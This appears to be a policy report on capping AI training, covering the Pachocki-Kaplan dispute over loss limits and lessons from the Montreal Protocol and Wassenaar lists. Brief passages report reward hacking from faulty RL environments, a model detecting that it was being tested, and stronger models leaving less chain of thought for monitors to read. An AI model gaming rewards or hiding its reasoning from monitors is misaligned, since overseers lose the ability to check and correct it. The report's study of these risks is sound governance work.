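Without a cap, a developer would divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on each stage produced the same gain. Under a binding cap, the developer can't legally use anything it would gain by spending more on pretraining, so any positive return at another stage is better. The second premise is therefore true almost by definition. How much a developer could still gain is less obvious, because the benefits of RL depend on the pretrained model.

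Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used RL on puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. Over the range they tested, results followed a simple rule:

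score = starting score + B × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ starting RL compute)

Each tenfold increase in RL compute added the same amount, B. Models with more pretraining started with higher scores and also had a larger B. A cap on pretraining would therefore lower the absolute return on RL but raise its return relative to pretraining.

Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For their model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. More pretraining brought diminishing returns, until the compute helped more in RL. They found a similar link between pretraining and RL in a larger model trained on mathematical text. But even their biggest chess pretraining runs used almost 600,000 times less compute than Meta used for Llama, so the percentages are of little use for deciding how to divide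 a frontier budget.

RL is also a slow way to learn. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training in RL than in pretraining. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in RL it may generate thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

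The level of the cap therefore matters a good deal. DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the 10²⁴ limit that MIRI drafted. A cap that low would hold back RL indirectly by weakening the models it starts from, while a cap near today's frontier would leave developers with excellent starting points.

### Pachocki's proposal and Kaplan's reply

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about a limit with a similar gap. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought.

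This would be an industry standard, not a treaty, and it would limit the result of pretraining instead of the compute used. That is an advantage over a fixed compute cap, because better algorithms lower the loss and bring a developer closer to the limit. A compute cap of 10²⁶ FLOP might restrain nobody. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, and many far less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

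Pachocki did not name a first limit, but expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November. At the pace Cotra and Denain estimated for 2026, the remaining drop of 0.032 to 0.052 would take two and a half to four months.

Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss does not measure what RL adds. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心), describes the reply in detail and includes the figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

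| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit prohibits any model whose loss falls below a chosen number, so a higher number is stricter. A limit of 0.87 would have allowed all four models in the table. A limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed o3 and o1, which scored 12 and 5.5 points higher, respectively. A limit of 0.903 would also have prohibited o3, but by a margin of only 0.001, which a small test set might not measure reliably. A limit of 0.91 would have prohibited all four, including GPT-4o, the weakest.

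As a loss limit became stricter, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, then o3, then GPT-4o and o1 together. A limit on the capability score would have stopped o3 first, followed by o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. No loss limit could have allowed GPT-4o and stopped o1, even though o1 scored 15.5 points higher. That gap is about a year's progress at the frontier, since Epoch AI found that its index rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024 and 8 points a year before that. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic's version of the index may use a slightly different scale.

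Anthropic's own models also improved without a fall in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on the company's separate scale, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. The figures do not separate the effect of RL from that of extra inference, but a limit on pretraining would cover neither.

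Kaplan also objects that developers could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how they reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) near the end of pretraining, or train partly for something other than predicting the next token. The finished product might be just as good after RL, and customers do not pay for low loss. A company would have to weaken its product or lie about it to look worse on a capability index.

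In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, AI Futures Project forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an extreme hypothetical case, a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such token in the test text makes its loss infinite. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they might struggle to decide whether an unusual training objective was a trick.

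Companies also cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would bring its models closer to any fixed limit. If one company used 30% more tokens for the same text and predicted the whole text equally well, its loss per token would fall from 0.76 to 0.58. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve most of the comparison problem with a shared test set. The auditors would also have to measure loss per character or per word, which is a case of re-measuring.

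Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. Developers would train smaller pretrained models with more RL, and might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, which are the tasks and scoring rules that a model practises on. A mistake in one can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended result. Kaplan says faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

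Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four Claude models that Anthropic post-trained at about the same time, in which lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19; Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10; Opus 5.5 scored 2.79; and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable was the most likely to detect that it was being tested. The comparison varied the strength of pretraining, not the amount of RL, so it does not show that more RL would have made any of the four more misaligned.

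OpenAI has the opposite worry, because its researchers found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects developers can use the stronger models as better monitors. Neither company has published an experiment that directly compares the two dangers.

Instead of a single limit, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements:

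- the capability of the model after all its training, with an index such as Epoch AI's
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how far AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work still involves people

Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. Kaplan would combine this with a proposal from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

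A test of the finished model would have ranked o1 and o3 correctly, but evaluators can only run it once the model exists, which is the reason MIRI gave for capping compute. Loss can be measured earlier, after pretraining and before most of the RL. Both measures require access to the model, so a treaty that used either would need far more intrusive inspection than one that counted operations.

### How developers would respond

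No government has yet imposed a binding cap on a single stage of AI development, so the third premise rests on what developers did for other reasons and what they say they would do. Their past behavior is strong evidence, since they raised RL budgets by several factors of ten within about a year, which shows that they can move quickly when the return is good. Kaplan's prediction is also some evidence because he helps decide how Anthropic, a leading developer, allocates its compute, although the company has an interest in which measure the industry adopts.

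Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build stronger ones despite the limit. They still support Pachocki's proposal because they think a limit that omits RL, though incomplete, is better than none, and that companies could amend it once they had a working standard. Their case for starting with a narrow limit therefore assumes that the people in charge can widen it in time.

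Developers might also use the time to find better training methods, as Lorica notes, citing Kaplan's post. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but cannot yet use. If the parties later relaxed the limit, or one company broke it, developers could apply these improvements all at once. Others could steal the improvements in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well.

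### When a route can no longer be closed

To tell when the move has become hard to reverse, states need signs they can check from outside. Five are reasonably observable: published methods, released model weights, installed serving capacity, dependent users, and states that gain from the gap. Most of these are already present for reasoning models, but states could still reverse some.

Methods are entrenched when a competent team that had no part in the original work can reproduce them from public documents. For reasoning models, DeepSeek met this test in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. Developers now have much more to draw on. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a guide to spending an RL budget, recommends covering many problems when there is time for only a few training steps, and making more attempts at each problem as the number of steps grows. Shen and colleagues released their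 code, models and data. No treaty can withdraw this knowledge, but using it at the frontier still takes a great many chips, so publication does not by itself prevent a cap on RL.

Released weights are equally permanent. Anyone who has downloaded R1's weights (its parameters) can keep running the model after a ban or train it further. *Beyond Training* notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model. But the weights people downloaded in 2025 do not improve unless someone spends more compute on them, and a later cap on RL could still restrict R1's successors. Ord adds that open weights are less valuable when a model needs a lot of inference, because someone with few chips cannot make full use of it.

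Serving capacity means the chips and data centres that companies use to run models for customers. It is costly to build but fairly easy to redirect, because the same chips can usually produce shorter answers, run other models or do scientific work. Capping inference would therefore cost the owners revenue without making their hardware useless. Serving capacity may be harder to find than training capacity, since companies can spread inference over many smaller sites, while a large training run benefits from being in one place. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce limits on inference. Fifteen already use commercial technology, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs its own models. States could therefore reverse this kind of entrenchment among cooperative companies, but not reliably inside a government that wanted to cheat.

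Users are dependent when a limit would interrupt work they have no other good way of doing. Subscriptions and prices give some indication of this dependence. By early 2025 OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference, which suggests some customers valued it highly. In August 2025, OpenAI relied on heavy post-training for GPT-5, its main model. Subscriber numbers do not show how many people need long reasoning and how many would accept a quicker answer. Governments could reverse this dependence by law, but every product built on the models would make that politically harder. Limiting only new models and leaving existing ones in service would meet less opposition, but users would then keep whatever capability the gap had already produced.

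The last sign is that some state's companies or armed forces would lose an advantage if the parties closed the gap. No state has yet gained from a gap in an AI cap, but it is easy to see which ones might. DeepSeek built R1 with about a tenth of the compute that Meta used for Llama, so RL that needs little compute is attractive to a country with fewer chips. A country with many data centres has more to gain from unlimited inference. Other parties could persuade such a state to close the gap by offering something in return, so this kind of entrenchment can in principle be reversed. It also delays the revision, because a state that benefits can withhold its consent to a new category while its companies build more capacity and attract more users.

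## Adjustments and amendments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers through an adjustment, which binds every party. To limit a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. On average, adjustments have taken effect about 8 months after adoption and amendments about 25 months after. Industry twice moved to substitutes that the treaty did not limit. Limits on one substitute took effect four years after the parties formally took up the problem, and limits on the other took about ten years.

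### How an adjustment works

The original treaty covered five CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and three halons, which they used in fire extinguishers. Each state has an annual limit on production and another on consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports. To check a limit, a state multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage from one tonne with the damage from a tonne of CFC-11. It then adds up the results for each group of chemicals:

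calculated level = tonnes₁ × potential₁ + tonnes₂ × potential₂ + …

A thousand tonnes of CFC-11 count as 1,000. A thousand tonnes of HCFC-22, a common substitute, count as only 55.

Article 2(9) of the current text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), sets out the steps of an adjustment:

1. The parties assess the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels that they convene at least a year beforehand.
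2. The treaty's secretariat circulates any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The United Nations Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies all parties.
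5. The adjustment takes effect for every party six months after that notification, unless the parties have chosen another date.

Parliaments do not have to ratify an adjustment, and a state that voted against it cannot opt out without leaving the treaty. The two fixed periods add up to a year, and the paperwork between the decision and the notification has usually taken about two more months, so an adjustment takes about 14 months from proposal to entry into force. The parties meet once a year, so a proposal that just missed the six-month deadline would take about 26 months.

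The parties have used the adjustment procedure mainly to tighten controls. In 1987 they agreed that developed countries would halve their CFC consumption from mid-1998. They then made two changes that no state had to ratify. In London in 1990 they replaced the cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996, with exceptions for essential uses.

The parties can also change the chemicals' ozone-depleting potentials. The United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996) records that in 1995 they lowered the value for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. This made little practical difference, because methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group and its limit is a percentage of its own past level. In a group of several chemicals, a new value for one would change how much of the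 others a country could use.

An adjustment cannot add a chemical to the treaty. Under Article 2(10), the parties add chemicals through the amendment procedure of the treaty's parent convention, which lets each state decide whether to ratify. The 1987 version had an extra clause, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003), under which a decision to add a chemical would become effective once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. The same paragraph referred to the amendment procedure, so it is unclear whether a vote alone would have been enough. The parties never tested the clause. They first added chemicals in 1990, through an amendment that states had to ratify and that also deleted the clause.

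### London 1990 and the record since

The London meeting allows a useful comparison because the same delegates adopted adjustments and an amendment in the same week. The adjustments tightened the limits on the original CFCs and halons and took effect on 7 March 1991. The amendment added ten more CFCs and two industrial solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and took effect 17 months later, on 10 August 1992. The procedure may not account for the whole difference, since the amendment also created a fund for developing countries and changed the voting rules, which gave governments more to consider.

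The delays in the table are counted from the last day of each meeting. Dates up to 2002 come from the Ozone Secretariat's handbook. Those for Kigali and Quito come from two United Nations documents, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017) and *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018). The date for the 2007 adjustment is the earliest the six-month rule allowed. The last column is based on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

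| Meeting | Adopted | Adjustments in force | Amendment in force | What the amendment added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 (8.2 months) | 10 August 1992 (25.4 months) | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform, the fund |
| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 23 September 1993 (9.9 months) | 14 June 1994 (18.6 months) | HCFCs, HBFCs, methyl bromide |
| Vienna | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 (8.0 months) | – | – |
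| Montreal | 17 September 1997 | 4 June 1998 (8.5 months) | 10 November 1999 (25.8 months) | Licences for imports and exports |
| Beijing | 3 December 1999 | 28 July 2000 (7.8 months) | 25 February 2002 (26.8 months) | Bromochloromethane, further HCFC controls |
| Montreal | 21 September 2007 | March 2008 at the earliest (6 months or more) | – | – |
| Kigali | 15 October 2016 | – | 1 January 2019 (26.5 months) | HFCs |
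| Quito | 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 (7.4 months) | – | – |

Leaving out 2007, adjustments took an average of 8.3 months from adoption to entry into force, and amendments took 24.6. The time for adjustments varies little because six of those months are fixed. The parties can set a later date for part of a package, as they did in 1995 when they postponed the methyl bromide changes to January 1997.

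The amendments could not take effect until enough national governments had ratified them. The 1997 amendment required twenty ratifications and could not take effect before 1 January 1999, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997). The twentieth ratification came in August 1999, and the amendment took effect 90 days later. The Kigali Amendment had its twenty ratifications after 13 months, but the parties had written a starting date of 1 January 2019 into the text, so about half of its delay was their choice.

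Unlike an adjustment, which binds all parties at the same time, an amendment binds only a first group of states when it enters into force. The United Nations' ratification record, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, shows that the United States ratified the Copenhagen amendment in March 1994, India and China in spring 2003, and Russia in December 2005. *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in the Dutch government's treaty database Verdragenbank, lists Angola as joining the London amendment in June 2011, 21 years after the London meeting. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported in November that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali amendment ten years after the Kigali meeting.

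### From CFCs to HCFCs to HFCs

As the limits on CFCs tightened, manufacturers of refrigerators, air conditioners and foams turned to HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons), which serve similar purposes and do much less damage to the ozone layer, but still some. The parties knew this by June 1990 at the latest. The London Amendment, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), lists HCFCs as "transitional substances". Each party that ratified it had to report how much it produced, imported and exported, but faced no limit on those amounts.

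The Copenhagen Amendment added a limit in November 1992 and took effect in June 1994, four years after the London meeting. For developed countries the limit itself began in 1996:

HCFC limit = 1989 HCFC consumption + 3.1% of 1989 CFC consumption

CFCs and HCFCs are both weighted by ozone-depleting potential, so the 3.1% was more generous than it looks. A country that had used 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1989 could add 3,100 weighted tonnes of HCFCs, which is about 56,000 actual tonnes of HCFC-22. The parties lowered the percentage to 2.8% in 1995, which still allowed 51,000 tonnes. They had closed the legal gap, but industry could still replace half of its CFCs with HCFCs, tonne for tonne.

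Developing countries had much longer. Under the 1995 adjustments they could increase their HCFC use freely until 2016 and did not have to stop until 2040. The 2007 adjustment brought the first limit forward to 2013 and the phase-out to 2030. It made an exception until 2040 for servicing existing refrigerators and air conditioners, with an allowance averaging 2.5% of earlier levels. Delegates reviewed the allowance in July 2025 and decided to keep it. By then the people who depended on HCFCs were mainly owners of old cooling equipment, and the parties chose to let them keep using it until it wore out.

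Because of these long grace periods, the late ratifications by China and India mattered less than they might seem to. When the two countries ratified in 2003, developing countries were not due to face an HCFC limit until 2016. Russia had no such grace period and ratified almost ten years after the limit began for other developed countries.

The next substitutes were HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments had recognised this by 1997, when they listed HFCs in the Kyoto Protocol. But Kyoto set emissions targets only for developed countries, while the Montreal Protocol was pushing the cooling industry worldwide towards HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note for the tenth anniversary, describes seven years of negotiations before the parties agreed on limits in October 2016. HFC consumption was then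 growing by 10–15% a year, mainly because companies were replacing CFCs and HCFCs. At that rate, consumption would have grown to between about 2 and 2.7 times its initial level over the seven years of talks.

By the time the parties agreed to limit HFCs, manufacturers and hot countries relied on them for air conditioning, so the parties staggered the dates. Limits began in 2019 for developed countries and in 2024 for most developing ones, and will begin in 2028 for a group that includes India and the Gulf states. The final cuts are 80% or 85%, so no group has to eliminate HFCs. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, seven years after the agreement.

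A faster procedure would not have brought in the HFC limits much sooner. If the parties could have added HFCs by adjustment, but had taken just as long to agree, the limits would have taken effect about 18 months earlier, out of roughly ten years from the start of talks. Most of the time went into reaching the decision. With HCFCs, the 29 months between the London and Copenhagen meetings also exceeded the 19 months before the amendment took effect, though by less. The main difference is that the parties had already put HCFCs in the treaty in 1990, under a name that implied they would be phased out, and had asked for data on them, whereas they took up HFCs only after companies had been installing them for years.

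Both moves loosely fit the definition of arbitrage. Companies kept selling refrigerants by switching to ones the rules did not limit, but governments wanted them to switch. Replacing a tonne of CFC-11 with a tonne of HCFC-22 removed about 95% of the ozone damage.

### Chemicals the parties have left unlisted

The treaty still does not cover some ozone-depleting chemicals, including n-propyl bromide, a solvent that companies adopted partly to replace solvents the parties had restricted. In 2001 the parties asked governments to warn industry about it and to urge users to avoid it where better alternatives existed, and asked their technical panel to report on its use every year. They did not add it to the list of controlled substances, so the treaty does not require any state to limit it. They had added another bromine compound, bromochloromethane, in 1999 through the Beijing Amendment.

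n-Propyl bromide is a very short-lived substance, one that mostly breaks down within months. Such substances are awkward for a treaty that assigns each chemical a fixed value, because much of what people release never reaches the ozone layer, and the share that does depends on where and when they release it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports a decision on these substances in 2023 and another in 2024, which asked the expert panels for updated information on the most widely used ones. More than two decades after the parties first raised concerns about n-propyl bromide, they are still at the stage of collecting evidence.

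Another gap is feedstocks, the controlled chemicals that a factory uses up completely in making something else. The definition of "production" has excluded them since the London Amendment, although some of the material escapes before it is used up. In November 2025 the parties discussed feedstocks again and postponed a decision. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026 they adopted 22 decisions, and the Ozone Secretariat's summary mentions no newly controlled chemical among them.

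One of those decisions did change how states count production. The parties approved steam plasma arc as a technology for destroying CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs, so states can now subtract the amounts they destroy this way. The parties did not need an adjustment or amendment, because the Protocol's definition of "production" already excludes amounts destroyed with technologies they approve. An AI agreement could likewise let its parties decide part of its counting rule later, such as how to count operations on one-bit parameters.

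### Why states accepted binding adjustments, and whether they would for AI

Governments rarely agree that a vote can tighten their obligations without their consent. The protocol's voting rule made that risk easier to accept. In the 1987 text, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the biggest users could block a change together. Developing countries used little and had almost no say under that rule. The London Amendment replaced it with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, so each group could block a change. An AI agreement that weighted votes by compute would protect the biggest users as the 1987 rule did, and a country with more than half of the world's AI chips could block any tightening alone.

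IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), a paper from an environmental advocacy group, credits the treaty's success to trusted scientific and technical advice, close personal ties and a commitment to fairness. These probably helped, but the industry was also unusually easy to regulate because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, in large plants that governments could find. Frontier AI pretraining is similar, since few companies can afford the largest runs. This is less true of reinforcement learning (RL), which other developers copied within months at low cost.

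The comparison with AI fails because CFCs had less harmful substitutes. When the limit on CFCs tightened, a chemical company could sell a different product that did the same job with much less harm. States could accept automatic tightening because the worst case was usually a costly conversion, and where no substitute existed they could agree exceptions for essential uses. The limits also apply to production and trade, not to use, so airlines can still rely on recycled halon for aircraft fire extinguishers. A developer under a pretraining-only cap could switch to RL or inference, but the harm that worries governments comes from the capability itself, so reaching the same capability another way would not reduce it. If the parties capped RL and inference too, developers would have no safer way to build an equally capable model, and each tightening would limit the capability they could reach.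 States with leading developers would have good reason to refuse a procedure that could impose such limits on them by vote.

Developing countries accepted the limits in exchange for extra time and funding. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, they had argued that they deserved access to the chemicals for their economic development and that industrialised countries had emitted nearly all the CFCs in the atmosphere. They received ten extra years to meet each obligation, and the London amendment added a Multilateral Fund to pay the agreed extra costs of complying. A country that did not get enough help could notify the secretariat, and the parties would not invoke non-compliance procedures against it until they had considered its case.

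The fund works because its experts can calculate what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory, but its money is getting tighter. During the negotiations, allAfrica reported that the technical panel had estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. The parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025 was 13 times that $695 million. A similar fund could give poorer countries access to AI services in return for accepting a cap. But the states that would have to give up a military or commercial lead are not poor, and nobody could calculate the "extra cost" of giving one up.

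Trade restrictions may transfer better to an AI agreement. The parties to the Protocol ban trade in controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty. Since the London Amendment, they have also treated a state as an outsider for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. A country that declined an amendment therefore risked losing its imports of those chemicals, which gave it a reason to ratify. Parties to an AI agreement could refuse to sell chips or rent data centres to any state that did not accept an amendment on RL. This would put pressure on countries that import their computing power, but little on a country that makes its own chips or supplies them to everyone else.

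The ozone parties can also check one another's compliance through atmospheric measurements, which no government controls. For HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of HCFC-22, these measurements imply emissions 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes higher than reports and industry estimates can explain. The parties have not resolved this discrepancy, but in November 2026 they encouraged states to share data voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis. A hidden RL run leaves no comparable trace, so a state asked to accept automatic tightening would have to trust that its rivals were complying, with much weaker means of checking.

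## Wassenaar control lists and the old limits on computer performance

The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls on arms and sensitive technology, is not a treaty, so changes to its control lists don't need ratification. By contrast, amendments to the Montreal Protocol have taken about two years to enter into force, mostly because governments had to ratify them. Wassenaar members once agreed on a new way to measure computer performance, and the United States put it into force a year after it was proposed. But any member can block a change, and since 2022 Russia has blocked several additions to the lists, including quantum computers.

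### How the lists change

Wassenaar replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee of 17 states that restricted exports to communist countries. It began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. China has never joined. Members keep one list of munitions and another of dual-use items, which are civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. The dual-use list includes certain computers, chips, sensors and lasers.

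Each member agrees to require a licence for exporting listed items, but it decides its own applications and no other member can overrule it. In 2018 a Chinese chipmaker ordered a listed machine from the Dutch company ASML. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the US government reportedly had to campaign to stop the Netherlands from granting the licence. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes the lists as politically but not legally binding. They still influence non-members. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel apply similar controls, and China has taken some entries in its own controls from the dual-use list.

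The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes the yearly process for revising the control lists. An Experts Group works on the lists during the year, and a plenary of all members, usually in December, decides by consensus. Governments then change their own regulations. When the pandemic prevented members from meeting in 2020, they left the 2019 lists in force for another year.

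The adoption of the new formula for computer performance shows how long each step can take. The dates come from *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls.

- In 2004, the US Departments of Defense and Energy assessed government needs and tested computers, which led to a new formula and a new limit.
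- In April 2005, a Wassenaar meeting received the proposal.
- In December 2005, the plenary agreed to it.
- On 3 February 2006, the US President sent Congress a justification, which American law required 60 days before the limit changed.
- On 24 April 2006, the bureau published the rule, which took effect the same day.

The decision took eight months, and national implementation took between four and five months. That is about as fast as a Montreal adjustment, but Wassenaar's members can also use the procedure to add a new category.

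Most of the delay came before Wassenaar's members received a proposal. In December 2000, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, recommended that a panel of experts consider replacing the old formula. The Commerce Department convened the panel in 2004, according to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006). The revision took 64 months from GAO's recommendation, including 52 months before the proposal.

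National implementation is often slower than it was in 2006. The United States adopted the changes from the December 2006 plenary on 5 November 2007, according to Intel. The EU has been more regular, with its updates for 2023, 2024 and 2025 each coming a little over 11 months after the plenary. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that the dates are so similar because the Commission has adopted the recent updates in September and published them two or three months later, after the European Parliament and the member states have had time to object. A proposal made in April that passes at the first plenary therefore reaches EU exporters about 19 months later.

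Some proposals do not pass the first time. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that adding a technology can take up to three years. CSIS does not break the figure down, but it is plausible given the calendar. An item that members first discuss in April and accept at the third December plenary takes 32 months to agree. Adopting national rules would bring the total to about 36 months at the American pace of 2006, or 43 at the usual European pace. A single government can delay an item indefinitely if it keeps objecting.

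### Russia's veto and the routes around it

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its objections have kept several new items off the dual-use list, including quantum computers, advanced chipmaking tools and some industrial 3D printing equipment. The other members cannot expel Russia because the Arrangement has no procedure for expulsion, and creating one would need Russia's consent.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still make routine changes to its control lists. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that at their meeting of 3–4 December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no new controls on quantum computing or chipmaking. The next plenary was due in Vienna in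 December 2026, and no outcome had appeared by 5 December.

The Wassenaar Arrangement seems able to adjust existing entries but not to add new categories of technology, though Russia seems to have been selective in its objections. Nine months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, members still agreed on new controls for supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion. The Russian government may have objected to particular technologies that it wanted to buy or sell, rather than to new categories in general. An AI cap could meet similar objections, since a new scaling method would be the kind of technology that some state wanted to keep free of controls.

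Other members started to act separately. Spain published a national list on 31 May 2023 and the Netherlands on 23 June, according to the University of Liège's *First EU autonomous controls on the export of dual-use items* (2023). In 2024, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, the United States, Japan and Norway adopted or expanded controls, most of them on quantum computing or semiconductors. The American rule of September 2024 covered 24 technologies and exempted exports to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified for the exemption on at least some of the technologies.

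Separate lists gave companies a new way around export controls. Goods move freely within the EU, so a company could send an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that more than half of EU members had added their own controls, and that the Commission warned of this "forum shopping".

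Except for surveillance technology, EU law lets the Commission add dual-use items to the common list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in international regimes or treaties. On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated this as sufficient in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), although the Arrangement had never adopted the items. People often call this approach "Wassenaar minus one", according to Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026).

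The regulation took effect on 15 November 2025. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that it was the first EU update to include emerging-technology items that the regimes had not agreed on. These entries have numbers in the 500s so that companies can tell them apart from those the regimes had agreed on. Quantum computers, for example, are 4A506. Britain adopted similar entries a month later.

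### Was the outside route faster?

Single governments could act quickly, but uniform European coverage took longer. The EU regulation came 29 months after Spain's list, slightly less than CSIS's estimate for a slow addition at Wassenaar. Much of that time went into finding a legal basis, and the second round was quicker. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) lists a first working paper from January 2026, and the resulting rules took effect ten months later, on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The rules added some advanced computing chips and more chipmaking equipment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

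SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* notes that the controls governments adopted outside Wassenaar covered items that members had already proposed and discussed there. The technical experts had agreed on much of the wording, and a smaller group of governments then took the decision that the plenary could not. So the Arrangement still works for drafting controls but has partly failed at adopting them.

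The smaller group covered fewer countries. India, Turkey and South Africa belong to Wassenaar but not to the EU, and none of them was among the eleven countries in the American scheme. Such gaps matter less for an export control than for a cap. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, so a Dutch licensing rule can restrict every buyer in the world. Under a cap, the state that refuses to join may be the one whose developers most need restraining, and a coalition could at most deny it more chips.

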